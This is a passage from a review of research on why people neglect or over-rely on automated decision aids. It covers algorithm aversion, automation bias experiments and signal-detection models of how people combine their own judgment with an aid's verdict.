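Beck and colleagues call knowingly choosing the worse source an "action error", or an "intent error" in later work. An observer can't distinguish it from failing to notice the aid (a recognition error) or misjudging its value (an appraisal error) by behavior alone, so a researcher has to find out what people believed.

Researchers can rule out appraisal errors by providing an aid that never errs, since nobody who knows this can expect to beat it. *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2015), a thesis that Beck supervised, used such an aid in a simulation of soldiers' decisions about whether to fire. Some participants could take the aid's advice and others had no aid. Depending on the group, correct decisions earned 0, 3 or 6 credit points.

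Participants with the machine made fewer errors. They were faster than participants without it when they chose correctly, but slower when they chose wrongly. They may have deliberated before rejecting the advice, as one would expect of an intent error. But inspecting a scene takes longer than copying an answer, so anyone who relied on their own eyes would have been slower, whatever their reason. The number of points had no significant effect, although larger rewards should discourage people from knowingly choosing the worse source. The points may have been worth too little to matter. Participants may also have doubted that the machine was perfect, as the Fort Sill students may have doubted the error counts.

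### A chance of being exactly right

A person may know that an algorithm has a smaller average error and still prefer a method that is more likely to be exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, report nine studies of this preference with 4,820 participants. They attribute it to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, an error of 2 feels much worse than no error, but an error of 12 feels almost the same as an error of 10.

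Suppose that the felt cost of an error is its square root. An algorithm is always off by 9, and a person is off by either 1 or 20, with equal chance:

| | Mean error | Mean squared error | Mean felt cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 9 | 81 | 3 |
| Person | 10.5 | 200.5 | 2.74 |

The algorithm is more accurate by either of the usual statistical measures, but the person's errors feel less bad overall, so someone who knew every figure in the table could still choose the person.

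Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose between methods by how likely they thought each was to give a near-perfect answer. People also preferred the method whose performance varied more, all else being equal. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes an experiment in which participants could pay to upgrade to a better forecasting model. They paid more for a model that was more likely to give a perfect forecast than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings.

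In other experiments, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. Some chose their own even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. This is the most direct evidence that people can reject an aid they know is more accurate on average.

The preference can't explain every case of neglect, because it applies only when errors differ in size. In a yes-or-no task such as finding a soldier or predicting a juror's opinion, every wrong answer is equally wrong, so someone who cares only about being right should choose whichever source is right more often. The preference also doesn't fully explain the neglect of the forecasting model in the 2015 airline task, where participants expected the model to rank more states exactly right than they would themselves.

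### What people want a prediction to achieve

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, followed this work with 16 studies of how people weigh errors of different sizes. He illustrates the idea with a penalty function, which gives the cost that a person attaches to an error of size e:

penalty = e^α

If α is 1, each extra unit of error adds the same penalty. If α is 2, as in models that minimise squared error, large errors are penalised disproportionately more than small ones. If α is between 0 and 1, sensitivity to each extra unit diminishes as the error grows. The square root in the example above corresponds to an α of 0.5. As α approaches 0, all misses come to count the same, so only the number of perfect answers matters.

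In one study, 250 people saw 35 flowers, each with five petals, and predicted how many petals would be spotted on the next flower. The mean number of spotted petals was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common number was 5. Predicting 3.2 would minimise squared error, and predicting 4 would minimise the average size of the error, but 68% of participants gave an answer within half a petal of 5. In two similar studies, people who did better on a short test of numerical skill were more likely to predict the most common outcome, so confusion about numbers is an unlikely explanation.

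In five other studies, people chose between methods of prediction, and their choice affected their pay. In one, 504 people chose between two models with the same expected pay. The first was always off by one, while the second was perfect on two forecasts in ten but off by four or eight on the rest. The first model was chosen by 92% of participants, so people don't pursue perfect answers regardless of the errors that come with them.

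A person would prefer the sometimes-perfect model only if their α were below about 0.13, and would predict five spotted petals only if it were below about 0.22. If the same function governed both choices, most people's α would have to lie in the narrow range between these values. A simpler explanation is that many participants in the flower study took "predict the next flower" as a request for the most likely outcome. Dietvorst acknowledges this possibility, and he deliberately did not pay those participants for accuracy.

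Two of the other choices between models are also weaker evidence than they appear. In each, about 87% of participants chose a model that was usually perfect but occasionally far off over one that minimised squared error. In one study, they did so even though the pay scheme favoured the other model by about six cents. But in both cases the chosen model also had the smaller average error (2.3 against 3.2 in that study), so someone with constant sensitivity to error would have chosen it too.

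In the most relevant study, 501 people saw three numbers and predicted the output of a "number machine", which combined the numbers by a fixed formula and then randomly added or subtracted one. After each of 20 practice predictions, they saw the correct answer and a model's prediction. They then chose whether the model's prediction or their own would determine their bonus, which was $1 minus ten cents for each unit of error.

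For half the participants, the model was always off by one. For the others, it guessed the random part, so it was exactly right half the time and off by two otherwise. Its average error was one in both cases, while participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average. Only 11 of the 501 participants did better than the model in practice. Yet 36% of those offered the steady model chose it, compared with 51% of those offered the variable one.

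The 15-point difference supports diminishing sensitivity, because the two models had the same average error and the same expected pay. But about half of the participants rejected even the variable model, and diminishing sensitivity alone could explain this only if they had an unusually strong preference for exact predictions. Suppose a participant's predictions were perfect on 20% of trials, off by one on 30%, by two on 20%, by three on 20% and by four on 10%. If the displeasure from an error equals the square root of its size, the average displeasure is 1.13 for these predictions, 1 for the steady model and 0.71 for the variable one. This participant should prefer either model to their own predictions.

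Some participants who rejected the model may have thought they were more accurate than it was. Dietvorst did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy or the model's, so the study can't distinguish a preference from a false belief. He suggests that people may remember forecasts only roughly, as right, close or wrong. Someone who remembered the steady model as "never right" and the variable one as "often right" might then make an appraisal error, wrongly concluding that the variable model had the smaller average error.

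The follow-up also matters for how researchers measure beliefs, because people who state a single number may be giving the most likely value instead of the average. Dietvorst cites a 1978 study in which students predicted that they would live ten years longer than average. Its author interpreted this as a self-serving bias, but the students may have been predicting the most common age at death, which can be well above the mean. In the United States in 2015, the most common age was 87 and the mean was 78.9. Similarly, a person whose forecasts usually miss by two but sometimes by 30 might say "two" when asked how far off they expect to be. A researcher who compared this answer with the person's mean error would find overconfidence, even if the person knew their own record perfectly.

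### When a preference for variance is a mistake

A preference can't be false in the way a belief can. If a prize goes only to the person who guesses the exact number of sweets in a jar, a method that is sometimes exact and sometimes far off is the right choice. Dietvorst suggests that people may learn to value exactness from such contests.

The preference becomes costly when losses grow with the size of the error. Chicago Booth gives the example of managers who forecast demand for a product and pay for unnecessary stock when they are wrong. Based on the figures in the table above, a manager's 100 forecasts would be off by a total of about 1,050 units, compared with 900 for the algorithm's. If the manager's job is to limit the cost of stock, choosing their own forecasts is a mistake, even if each near-perfect forecast is satisfying.

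People might not want to apply the preference to a hundred forecasts at once. Dietvorst raises this possibility but has not tested it. If people chose the algorithm for a whole year of forecasts but chose themselves for each day's forecast, their daily choices would go against their own policy and could fairly be called a bias.

If people choose the method they think is most likely to be near-perfect, they may still be relying on a false belief about that likelihood. In the 2015 airline task, even people who had seen their own results expected to rank almost four times as many states exactly right as they would. A person can be right about their average error and still greatly overestimate their chance of a perfect answer. Correcting the belief about averages would then have no effect, but correcting the belief about perfect answers might.

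People may also fail to compare the algorithm with themselves at all. Chicago Booth describes another study by Dietvorst, in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept using human forecasts, although they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask only whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it. On this account, someone with a goal of 90% would reject an aid that is right on 80% of slides and carry on alone at 67%. Unlike the preference for exactness, this explanation also applies to yes-or-no tasks. Rejecting the aid for this reason is also a clearer mistake, because the person's own judgement falls even further short of the goal.

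### The wish to contribute

People may also override an aid because they want a part in the result. Some of the Fort Sill students, for instance, felt that they should earn their coupons by their own work. If this wish is strong, people are likely to intervene even when the aid is much better than they are.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured how much people intervene. They define a person's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the person's decision that remains once the system's verdict is known:

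responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's decision, Y is the system's verdict, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A person who always copies the system scores 0, and one whose decisions are unrelated to its verdicts scores 1.

Sixty students played quality inspectors, who had to accept or reject items according to the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. For half the students the overlap was large, which gave them a sensitivity (d′) of 1, enough to be right about 69% of the time without help. For the others it was smaller, and their d′ was 2.3, enough for about 87%. Each student judged 100 items with a system whose d′ was 1 and 100 with one whose d′ was 2.3, and learned after every item whether they had been right. The researchers compared students' responsibility with that of an ideal user:

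| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Ideal responsibility | Actual responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was among weak judges with a good system. Their combined d′ was 2.0, so they would have done better by copying the system every time.

A responsibility of 46% suggests that these students overrode the system on perhaps one item in ten, not nearly half. Someone who accepts half of all items and goes against the system 10% of the time, whichever verdict it gives, has a responsibility of 47%. At the ideal score of 12%, that person would go against it less than 2% of the time, so the students should have overridden it on about one item in sixty.

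Douer and Meyer attribute the gap to overconfidence. The weaker judges rightly used different cutoff lengths depending on the system's verdict, but the cutoffs were only about half as far apart as ideal. People would do this if they knew the system's accuracy but thought they would be right 83% of the time on their own. They would also do it if they knew their own accuracy but thought the system was right on 73% of items instead of 87%. A person who knew both accuracies but wanted some say in the decision could behave the same way.

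The students' ratings don't show which explanation is right. On a scale from 1 to 7, the weaker judges rated their own ability at 4.5 on average, and students as a whole rated the better system at 5.4. This suggests the weaker judges knew the system was better, but the scale can't show whether they knew how much better. The researchers did not ask whether students wanted to contribute. They had told the students that their mission was to compare the two systems' performance and contribution, which gave the students a reason to keep judging the items themselves.

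These results therefore show that people intervene too much with a system that outperforms them, but not that they do so because they want to contribute. A better test would tell all participants both accuracy figures and vary only whether a correct override counts as the participant's own achievement.

### Following an aid without checking it

People can also over-rely on automated aids for reasons other than accuracy. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked on a simulated flight. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could err but that the map and gauges were always right.

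The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and all but one student followed at least one.

Overrating the aid did not cause these errors, since students estimated that it was right about 81% of the time when it was actually right about 94% of the time. Every student with the aid also correctly recalled that the other instruments were fully accurate, yet they often followed the aid instead. However, the students gave their estimates after the task, so some may have trusted the aid more while using it.

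Students who thought the aid had given wrong instructions more often had followed fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). Their beliefs about the aid may still have led them to check it more, but the beliefs may also have resulted from checking, since catching a wrong instruction gives a student reason to think less of the aid.

Skitka considers two explanations, that students looked at the gauges but gave them too little weight, or that they did not look at all. To find out, the researchers gave other students written scenarios that stated what each source indicated and how reliable it was. In one, a pilot's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The 70 students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that automation bias comes from failing to check. The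 evidence is indirect, since students reading a scenario may reason more carefully just because they have more time than students using a joystick.

Two further scenarios showed that people may also follow the less reliable source because its advice seems safer. When a car's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, people tended to follow whichever recommended stopping, particularly in a safe neighbourhood. In a similar scenario about a nuclear reactor, they favoured shutting it down, particularly if overheating could release radioactivity.

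Skitka describes this as a bias toward action, but it can be sensible. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time do not. If overheating and normal operation were equally likely beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the chance of overheating is about 31%. If an undetected fault would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, shutting down is the better choice, even though it means following the less accurate source.

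### Whether attention can be directed by instruction

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in over-reliance. People monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and automation bias depends on similar processes. Experts and beginners are both susceptible, and simple practice does not solve the problem. This explains how people can over-rely on an aid that they underrate, since their opinion of the gauges has no effect if they aren't looking at them. Their mistake is closer to a recognition error than an intent error, because they have not weighed the alternative and rejected it.

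Saving attention can be reasonable if checking is demanding. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it, so relying on it helped them overall. But their joystick control was not significantly better, and they did not report less effort. Students without the aid had to watch the instruments all the time, and this apparently did them little harm. Checking the aid's instructions would probably not have taken much effort either.

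The review also says training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment partly supports this. Its 144 students worked alone or in pairs, again with six opportunities for each kind of error. Neither working in pairs nor seeing the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions made a significant difference. Students told they must check every instruction followed 3.31 of the six wrong ones on average, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students told only that they could check.

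However, a third form of training did help. The researchers told some students that people tend to over-rely on such aids, described both kinds of error and explained how to avoid them. These students followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average. The training reduced these errors by about a third but had no effect on missed events. This may be because a wrong instruction is itself a reminder to check, whereas nothing prompts a person to look for an event that the aid has not announced.

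A warning may also change where people look without making them look longer. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, compared people who had learned that the system made errors with a control group. On one task, the warned group spent an average of 74 seconds on the detail pages at one level of information, compared with 48 in the control group. But they spent only 121 seconds on that level's main pages, compared with 234. The times varied so much between people that the increase on the detail pages could easily be due to chance. A third group, whom the researchers made responsible for the decision, spent about as long as the control group on both kinds of page.

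## The view that people combine two sources of evidence badly

People who know exactly how often they and an aid make errors, and who want only to be right, could still do badly with the aid if they combine the two sources of evidence incorrectly. To test this, researchers use signal detection theory to calculate the best result a person of known ability could get with an aid of known accuracy, then compare it with what people achieve.

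### Evidence, threshold and sensitivity

In the 2017 experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people looked at a square of tiny blue and orange dots and said which colour was more common. Each dot had a 52% chance of being orange in an "orange" image and a 48% chance in a "blue" one.

As with the soldier slides, the theory treats a person's impression of an image as a number, here how orange it looks. The numbers for the two kinds of image form overlapping bell curves, so the person needs a threshold (also called a criterion or cutoff) and answers "orange" whenever the number is above it. If orange counts as the signal, lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms.

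Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Researchers cannot observe the curves, but they can calculate the distance from a person's answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2. If that person lowers their threshold by half a standard deviation, hits rise to 93% and false alarms to 31%, but d′ is still 2. The threshold has its own measure, which goes from 0 to −0.5 in this example:

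c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

With a threshold of 0, a judge whose d′ is 1, 2 or 3 is right on 69%, 84% or 93% of cases.

The best threshold depends on p, the probability of a signal before the person looks. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the study *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the formula for when both kinds of error are equally bad:

c* = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

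If 80% of the images are orange, a person with a d′ of 2 should lower their threshold to −0.69, and a person with a d′ of 1 should lower it to −1.39. The person with the lower d′ should move it further because their own impression is less reliable.

### Moving the threshold after the aid's verdict

An aid's verdict changes p. In Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985), which builds on this idea, a person uses a low threshold when the aid reports a signal and a high one otherwise. If half the images are orange and the aid is right on 93% of them, a report of "orange" raises p from 0.5 to 0.93 and lowers the best threshold for a person with a d′ of 2 to −1.3. The average blue image gives an impression of −1, so this person should contradict the aid only when an image looks even bluer than a typical blue one. When the aid reports "blue", the best threshold is +1.3.

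The combined hit rate is an average over the signals that the aid detects and those it misses:

combined hit rate = h × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − h) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

Here h is the aid's hit rate, c₊ and c₋ are the person's thresholds after the aid reports a signal and after it reports no signal, and Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. Replacing h with the aid's false-alarm rate and d′/2 with −d′/2 gives the combined false-alarm rate. The combined hit and false-alarm rates together give a combined d′.

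Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, used the model to calculate how much a yes-or-no aid can help. A person and an aid who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, they can reach 1.08, and if it is 2, they can reach 2.06. A simple formula comes close to the exact results:

combined d′ ≈ √(person's d′² + aid's d′² − 0.3 × person's d′ × aid's d′)

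Combining a person's judgment with an aid's helps most when the two are about equally good. When the aid is much better, the person adds almost nothing and can easily make the result worse by interfering. A much weaker aid also adds almost nothing, and it does harm if the person trusts it too much.

People generally move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after β, another measure of the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. They also describe an early study in which people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. The listeners' thresholds differed less between cues than they should have. The exception was a highly accurate cue, which seemed to make people listen less carefully, even though the sound was still better evidence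 than the cue.

### Seven ways to combine two judges

Moving a threshold too little would lead people to neglect an aid, but so would other habits. Bartlett and McCarley therefore compared people's performance with the predictions of seven rules. For a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 3, the rules give these results:

| Rule | How the pair reaches an answer | Combined d′ | Right answers |
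|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, weighting each by its d′ | 3.16 | 94% |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person moves their threshold by the ideal amount | 3.00 | 93% |
| Better judge | Always uses the answer of the more sensitive judge | 3.00 | 93% |
| Equal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence with equal weights | 2.83 | 92% |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on 93% of trials and the person on 7% | 2.77 | 92% |
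| No/no | Answers "no" only if both judges do | 2.41 | 81% |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | 1.77 | 81% |

The two weighting rules apply only if the aid reports how strong its evidence is. Optimal weighting gives √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and equal weighting gives (1 + 3)/√2 = 2.83.

Probability matching is a habit people show in guessing games. If a light is green on a random 80% of trials, always guessing green is right 80% of the time. People who instead guess green on 80% of trials are right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Applied to the aid, the rule gives a hit rate of 0.933 × 0.933 + 0.067 × 0.691 = 0.917 and a false-alarm rate of 0.083, for a d′ of 2.77. With coin flips, the hit rate is the average of 0.933 and 0.691, or 0.812. The no/no rule is right only as often as the coin flip, but its d′ is higher because d′ does not measure the rule's strong bias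 towards "yes".

Equal weighting does worse here than leaving everything to the aid. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, derived the same formula for two people who tell each other how confident they are. It implies that two people judging together beat the better one alone only if the weaker judge's sensitivity is more than about 41% of the stronger's. In their experiments, pairs looked for a faint target, answered separately and discussed any disagreement. Pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better member. When the researchers secretly blurred one person's view so much that the ratio fell below about 40%, most pairs did worse than their better member.

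### An aid that was right 93% of the time

Bartlett and McCarley asked participants to imagine that they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral. The researchers described the aid as a chemical test that was right 93% of the time. Its result appeared before each image. After practising, everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, in either order, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

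The aid's d′ was 3. A computer generated its verdicts by adding random errors to the true answers, without analysing the images, so its errors were unrelated to how hard an image was for people. The formulas assume this kind of independence, which was doubtful in the soldier task.

In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the aid gave a colour and a number showing the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, with 37 participants, it gave only the colour. In the third, with 36 participants, the aid gave both again, and participants gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one.

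The results were nearly identical. Without the aid, participants had hit rates of 82% or 83% and false-alarm rates of 13% or 14%, which correspond to a d′ of about 2. With it, they had hit rates of 89% or 90% and false-alarm rates of 8% to 10%, for a d′ of about 2.6. The aid raised the share of right answers from about 84% to 90%, but participants would have been right 93% of the time if they had copied it.

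The last column below shows how far each rule's predictions, calculated from participants' unaided performance, differed from their performance with the aid across all three experiments:

| Rule | Combined d′ for a person with a d′ of 2 | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | 3.54 | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 3.27 | +0.69 |
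| No/no | 3.09 | +0.46 |
| Better judge | 3.00 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.91 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest to participants' level of performance, but they were probably not using it. A person who follows the aid on 93% of trials almost never contradicts it, and these participants contradicted it much more often.

Participants also seem to have ignored the numbers that came with the aid's verdicts. Because of how the researchers generated the aid's evidence, a verdict of "Orange 2.14" had a 99.8% chance of being right, while "Orange 0.10" had a 57% chance. Participants knew only that a higher number meant a more reliable verdict, but they could still have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low. With a dividing line at about 0.55, a person with a d′ of 2 who followed this rule would be right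 on about 96% of images. The numbers brought no detectable benefit, even when participants were earning points. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of reading and remembering them.

Another possible reason is that people did not understand a figure like 2.14. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested this by having the aid express its certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, or in words with or without a graphic. People performed about equally poorly with every format.

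### Baggage, faces and human partners

People do no better on tasks more realistic than judging coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in colour X-ray images of bags, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied, among other things, how common knives were and whether the aid gave its verdict before or after the image appeared. In all three, performance was closest to the coin-flip rule, so participants used the aid even less effectively than people had with the dots.

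In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help them decide whether two faces belonged to the same person. People using the system did worse than the system alone, and their results were again closest to the least efficient rules.

People combine evidence better with each other than with automated aids. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that teams of a person and an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people. The pairs studied by Bahrami and colleagues performed about as well as the researchers' formula allowed, even when nobody told them which answers were right. So people seem able to weigh a second opinion in at least some settings.

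Conversation may explain why people gain more from a human partner than from an automated aid. When the researchers let pairs exchange only their answers, and one member then decided alone, the pairs did no better than their better member. An aid that gives only a verdict allows the same limited exchange. But aids that also stated their certainty didn't help people more, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. People can question a human partner, and talking may make them reconsider their own evidence, which reading a number does not.

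### Small shifts or outright deference

Bartlett and McCarley then fitted models to individual participants' answers. One, the contingent criterion model, allowed each person's threshold to move by any amount. On average, participants lowered it to −0.54 when the aid reported orange and raised it to 0.60 when it reported blue. The ideal thresholds were −1.19 and 1.19, so people moved about half as far as they should have, much like the weaker quality inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment.

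The other main model assumed that each person settles disagreements with the aid by deferring to it with some fixed probability. It fitted the data as well as the contingent criterion model, scoring 2374 against 2375 on a measure where lower is better and a difference of three counts as meaningful. The better-judge and no/no rules scored 2652 and 4120.

The researchers prefer the contingent criterion because the deference model fits only if people's rates of deference are spread evenly from never to always, which they find implausible. They say the thresholds show a tendency shared by all participants. But the statistics they cite describe the average threshold, and participants probably differed widely around it. Someone with a d′ of 2 who moved their threshold by the average amounts would reach a combined d′ of about 2.9, but the participants reached only about 2.6. Either some of them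 hardly moved their thresholds, or they looked at the images less carefully when they had the aid, as the listeners with the accurate cue seem to have done.

Under the threshold model, people override the aid when their own impression is strong, whereas under the random-deferral model they override it equally often whether or not they are sure. The pattern puzzles of Cohen and colleagues favour the threshold model, since students adopted the AI's answer much less often when they were confident. People may also do both. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports two experiments in which people judged numerical readings with an aid. In the best-fitting model, participants switched at random between moving a threshold and deferring to the aid.

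Overall accuracy cannot show which mistake people make. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking advice as a detection task of its own, in which the "signal" is that the advice is right:

accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − f) + (1 − P) × A × t

Suppose a person is right 84% of the time and the aid 93%, as with the dots. Someone who follows the aid in a random two-thirds of disagreements will be right 90% of the time. Someone who takes 48% of the aid's right advice and 20% of its wrong advice when they disagree will also be right 90% of the time. Only the second person can tell good advice from bad, but they take too little of the good advice.

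The same paper describes an alternative in which the person doesn't have to combine the two sources. A person and an AI answer independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. With the same accuracies, about 96% of the answers would be right. The calculation assumes that the two people err independently, but two people looking at the same difficult image often make the same mistake.

### Whether false beliefs could cause the same errors

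A person who applies the contingent criterion model perfectly can still move their threshold too little. The formula for the best threshold requires two estimates, the aid's accuracy (which gives p) and one's own d′. Someone who overrates their own d′ divides by too large a number, so the shift comes out too small. Underrating the aid has the same effect. Several sets of beliefs would have led participants in the dot experiments to move their thresholds about as far as they did:

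| Believed own accuracy | Believed accuracy of the aid | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (about right) | 93% (right) | 1.2 |
| 99% | 93% | 0.6 |
| 85% | 77% | 0.6 |
| 93% | 85% | 0.6 |

In the last row, the person almost exactly reverses the two accuracies. Poor combination is therefore not always an alternative to the belief-based views. Those views predict a small shift, and we cannot tell from aided performance alone whether the shift comes from a false belief or a poor rule for combining the evidence.

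Participants in these experiments would have had to hold false beliefs despite a good deal of contrary evidence. The researchers had told them the aid's accuracy, and they learned after every image whether they had been right. To believe that they were right 99% of the time, they would have had to overlook about 14 errors in every 100 images. This is possible, since people in Sieck and Arkes's juror task remained overconfident by about 11 points after similar feedback.

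False beliefs less easily explain why participants didn't use the aid's numbers. A person who overrates their own eyesight still has reason to treat "Orange 2.14" differently from "Orange 0.10". Averaging the two sources also works well even when the weights are wrong. A person with a d′ of 2 should give their own evidence two-thirds as much weight as the aid's. To do as badly as the participants did, a person who was averaging would have to give their own evidence about four and a half times as much weight as the aid's. It is more likely that the participants weren't averaging at all.

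People also move their thresholds too little when there is no aid. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, about 200 people in each of five conditions had reason to move their threshold, for example because one answer was more likely or earned a larger reward. The average shift was too small in every condition. A low opinion of machines can't explain this, but overrating one's own d′ could, since the same formula applies.

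*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* comes closer to separating the effects of false beliefs from those of a poor decision rule. People chose between two categories in one task and set the threshold between them in the other. False beliefs about how common each category is, or about how much the evidence varies, should reduce the shift in people's thresholds equally in both tasks. People moved their thresholds too little in both, but the shortfall was larger when they chose between categories. This difference suggests a poor rule such as probability matching, though false beliefs could still explain the shortfall common to both tasks. The experiment didn't include an aid, but a researcher could adapt it by asking people to set a threshold after each of an aid's verdicts.

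Beliefs do seem to matter when people have an aid. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports two face-matching experiments in which people made more accurate decisions with the system if they thought it was better than they were. This fits the idea of perceived utility, but it is a correlation, and people might think better of an aid because they are good at using it.

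The most direct test would measure beliefs and behaviour in the same people. Before and during the task, participants would estimate how often they and the aid are right. The researcher would then compare the threshold implied by these estimates with the one each person used. A participant who moves their threshold by only 0.6 is using a poor rule if they correctly estimate 85% for themselves and 93% for the aid, but is applying a good rule to false beliefs if they estimate the reverse.

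People's general estimates may differ from how sure they feel about a particular case, so the researcher should also ask for a probability before and after the aid gives each verdict. Suppose a participant is 70% sure that an image is blue, and an aid that is right 93% of the time reports orange. The odds are 0.70/0.30 for blue and 0.93/0.07 for orange, so the participant should end up 85% sure that the image is orange. If they say 60%, they have combined the evidence badly. A participant who starts out 95% sure of blue should end up 59% sure of blue and keep their answer. If participants who do this are right only 70% of the time when they say "95%", they are combining the evidence correctly but starting from an overconfident estimate.

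## Whether a more uncertain task makes reliance worse

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people facing uncertainty replace hard calculations with rules of thumb. If people also use such rules to judge themselves and their aids, reliance should get worse as a task becomes more uncertain. That would hurt people who are often wrong, who have the most to gain from a good aid.

The competing explanations make different predictions about what happens as a task gets harder:

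| Explanation | Prediction for a harder task |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence in oneself | Confidence falls less than accuracy, so people neglect good aids more |
| False beliefs about the aid | Either direction, because people spot fewer of the aid's errors |
| Aims other than accuracy | People have less attention to spare for checking, so they follow wrong advice more |
| Poor combination of evidence | People give the aid only slightly more weight when they should give it much more |

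A more uncertain task could make false beliefs about an aid either worse or better, because people often detect an aid's errors by comparing its answers with their own. When the task is hard, they miss some of those errors. This makes them less likely to lose trust in a good aid unfairly, but also less likely to notice that a bad aid doesn't deserve their trust.

### A 72%-accurate aid on two tasks

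Suppose a person knows that an aid is right 72% of the time, and relies on whichever of the two seems more accurate:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy | 85% | 60% |
| Person's belief about their own accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Aid's accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Choice | Themselves | Themselves |
| Effect of the choice on accuracy | 13 points better | 12 points worse |

The rule is sensible, and the person applies it correctly both times. It fails on the hard task only because their confidence falls by 10 points while their accuracy falls by 25. A belief of 71% would be harmless, because it would not reverse the comparison.

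Someone who could not tell the two tasks apart, and met them equally often, would be right 72.5% of the time on average. They would do slightly better overall by relying on themselves than on the aid, but would lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on the hard task. People can therefore rely poorly on an aid in hard tasks because they don't know which tasks are hard, even if they don't generally overrate themselves.

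### The hard–easy effect and its critics

The example assumes that overconfidence grows with difficulty, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977. In their data on two-choice general-knowledge questions, people were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of this pattern is a statistical artefact. One cause is that the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%. People who are purely guessing should say 50%, so any slip in using the scale makes them look overconfident, while people who are certain and always right should say 100%, so any slip makes them look underconfident.

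Another cause is that researchers use accuracy both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. Suppose that people answer 75% of all questions of some kind correctly and report 75% confidence. If a researcher happens to pick a batch on which they get only 70% right, the batch looks hard and the people look overconfident by five points. If the researcher happens to pick one on which they get 80% right, the batch looks easy and the same people look underconfident.

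The third cause is regression to the mean. Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly related, so when accuracy on a set is unusually low, confidence tends to be closer to average. Part of this comes from measurement error, but part may remain even with perfect measurement, because people have only a rough idea of how hard a set is.

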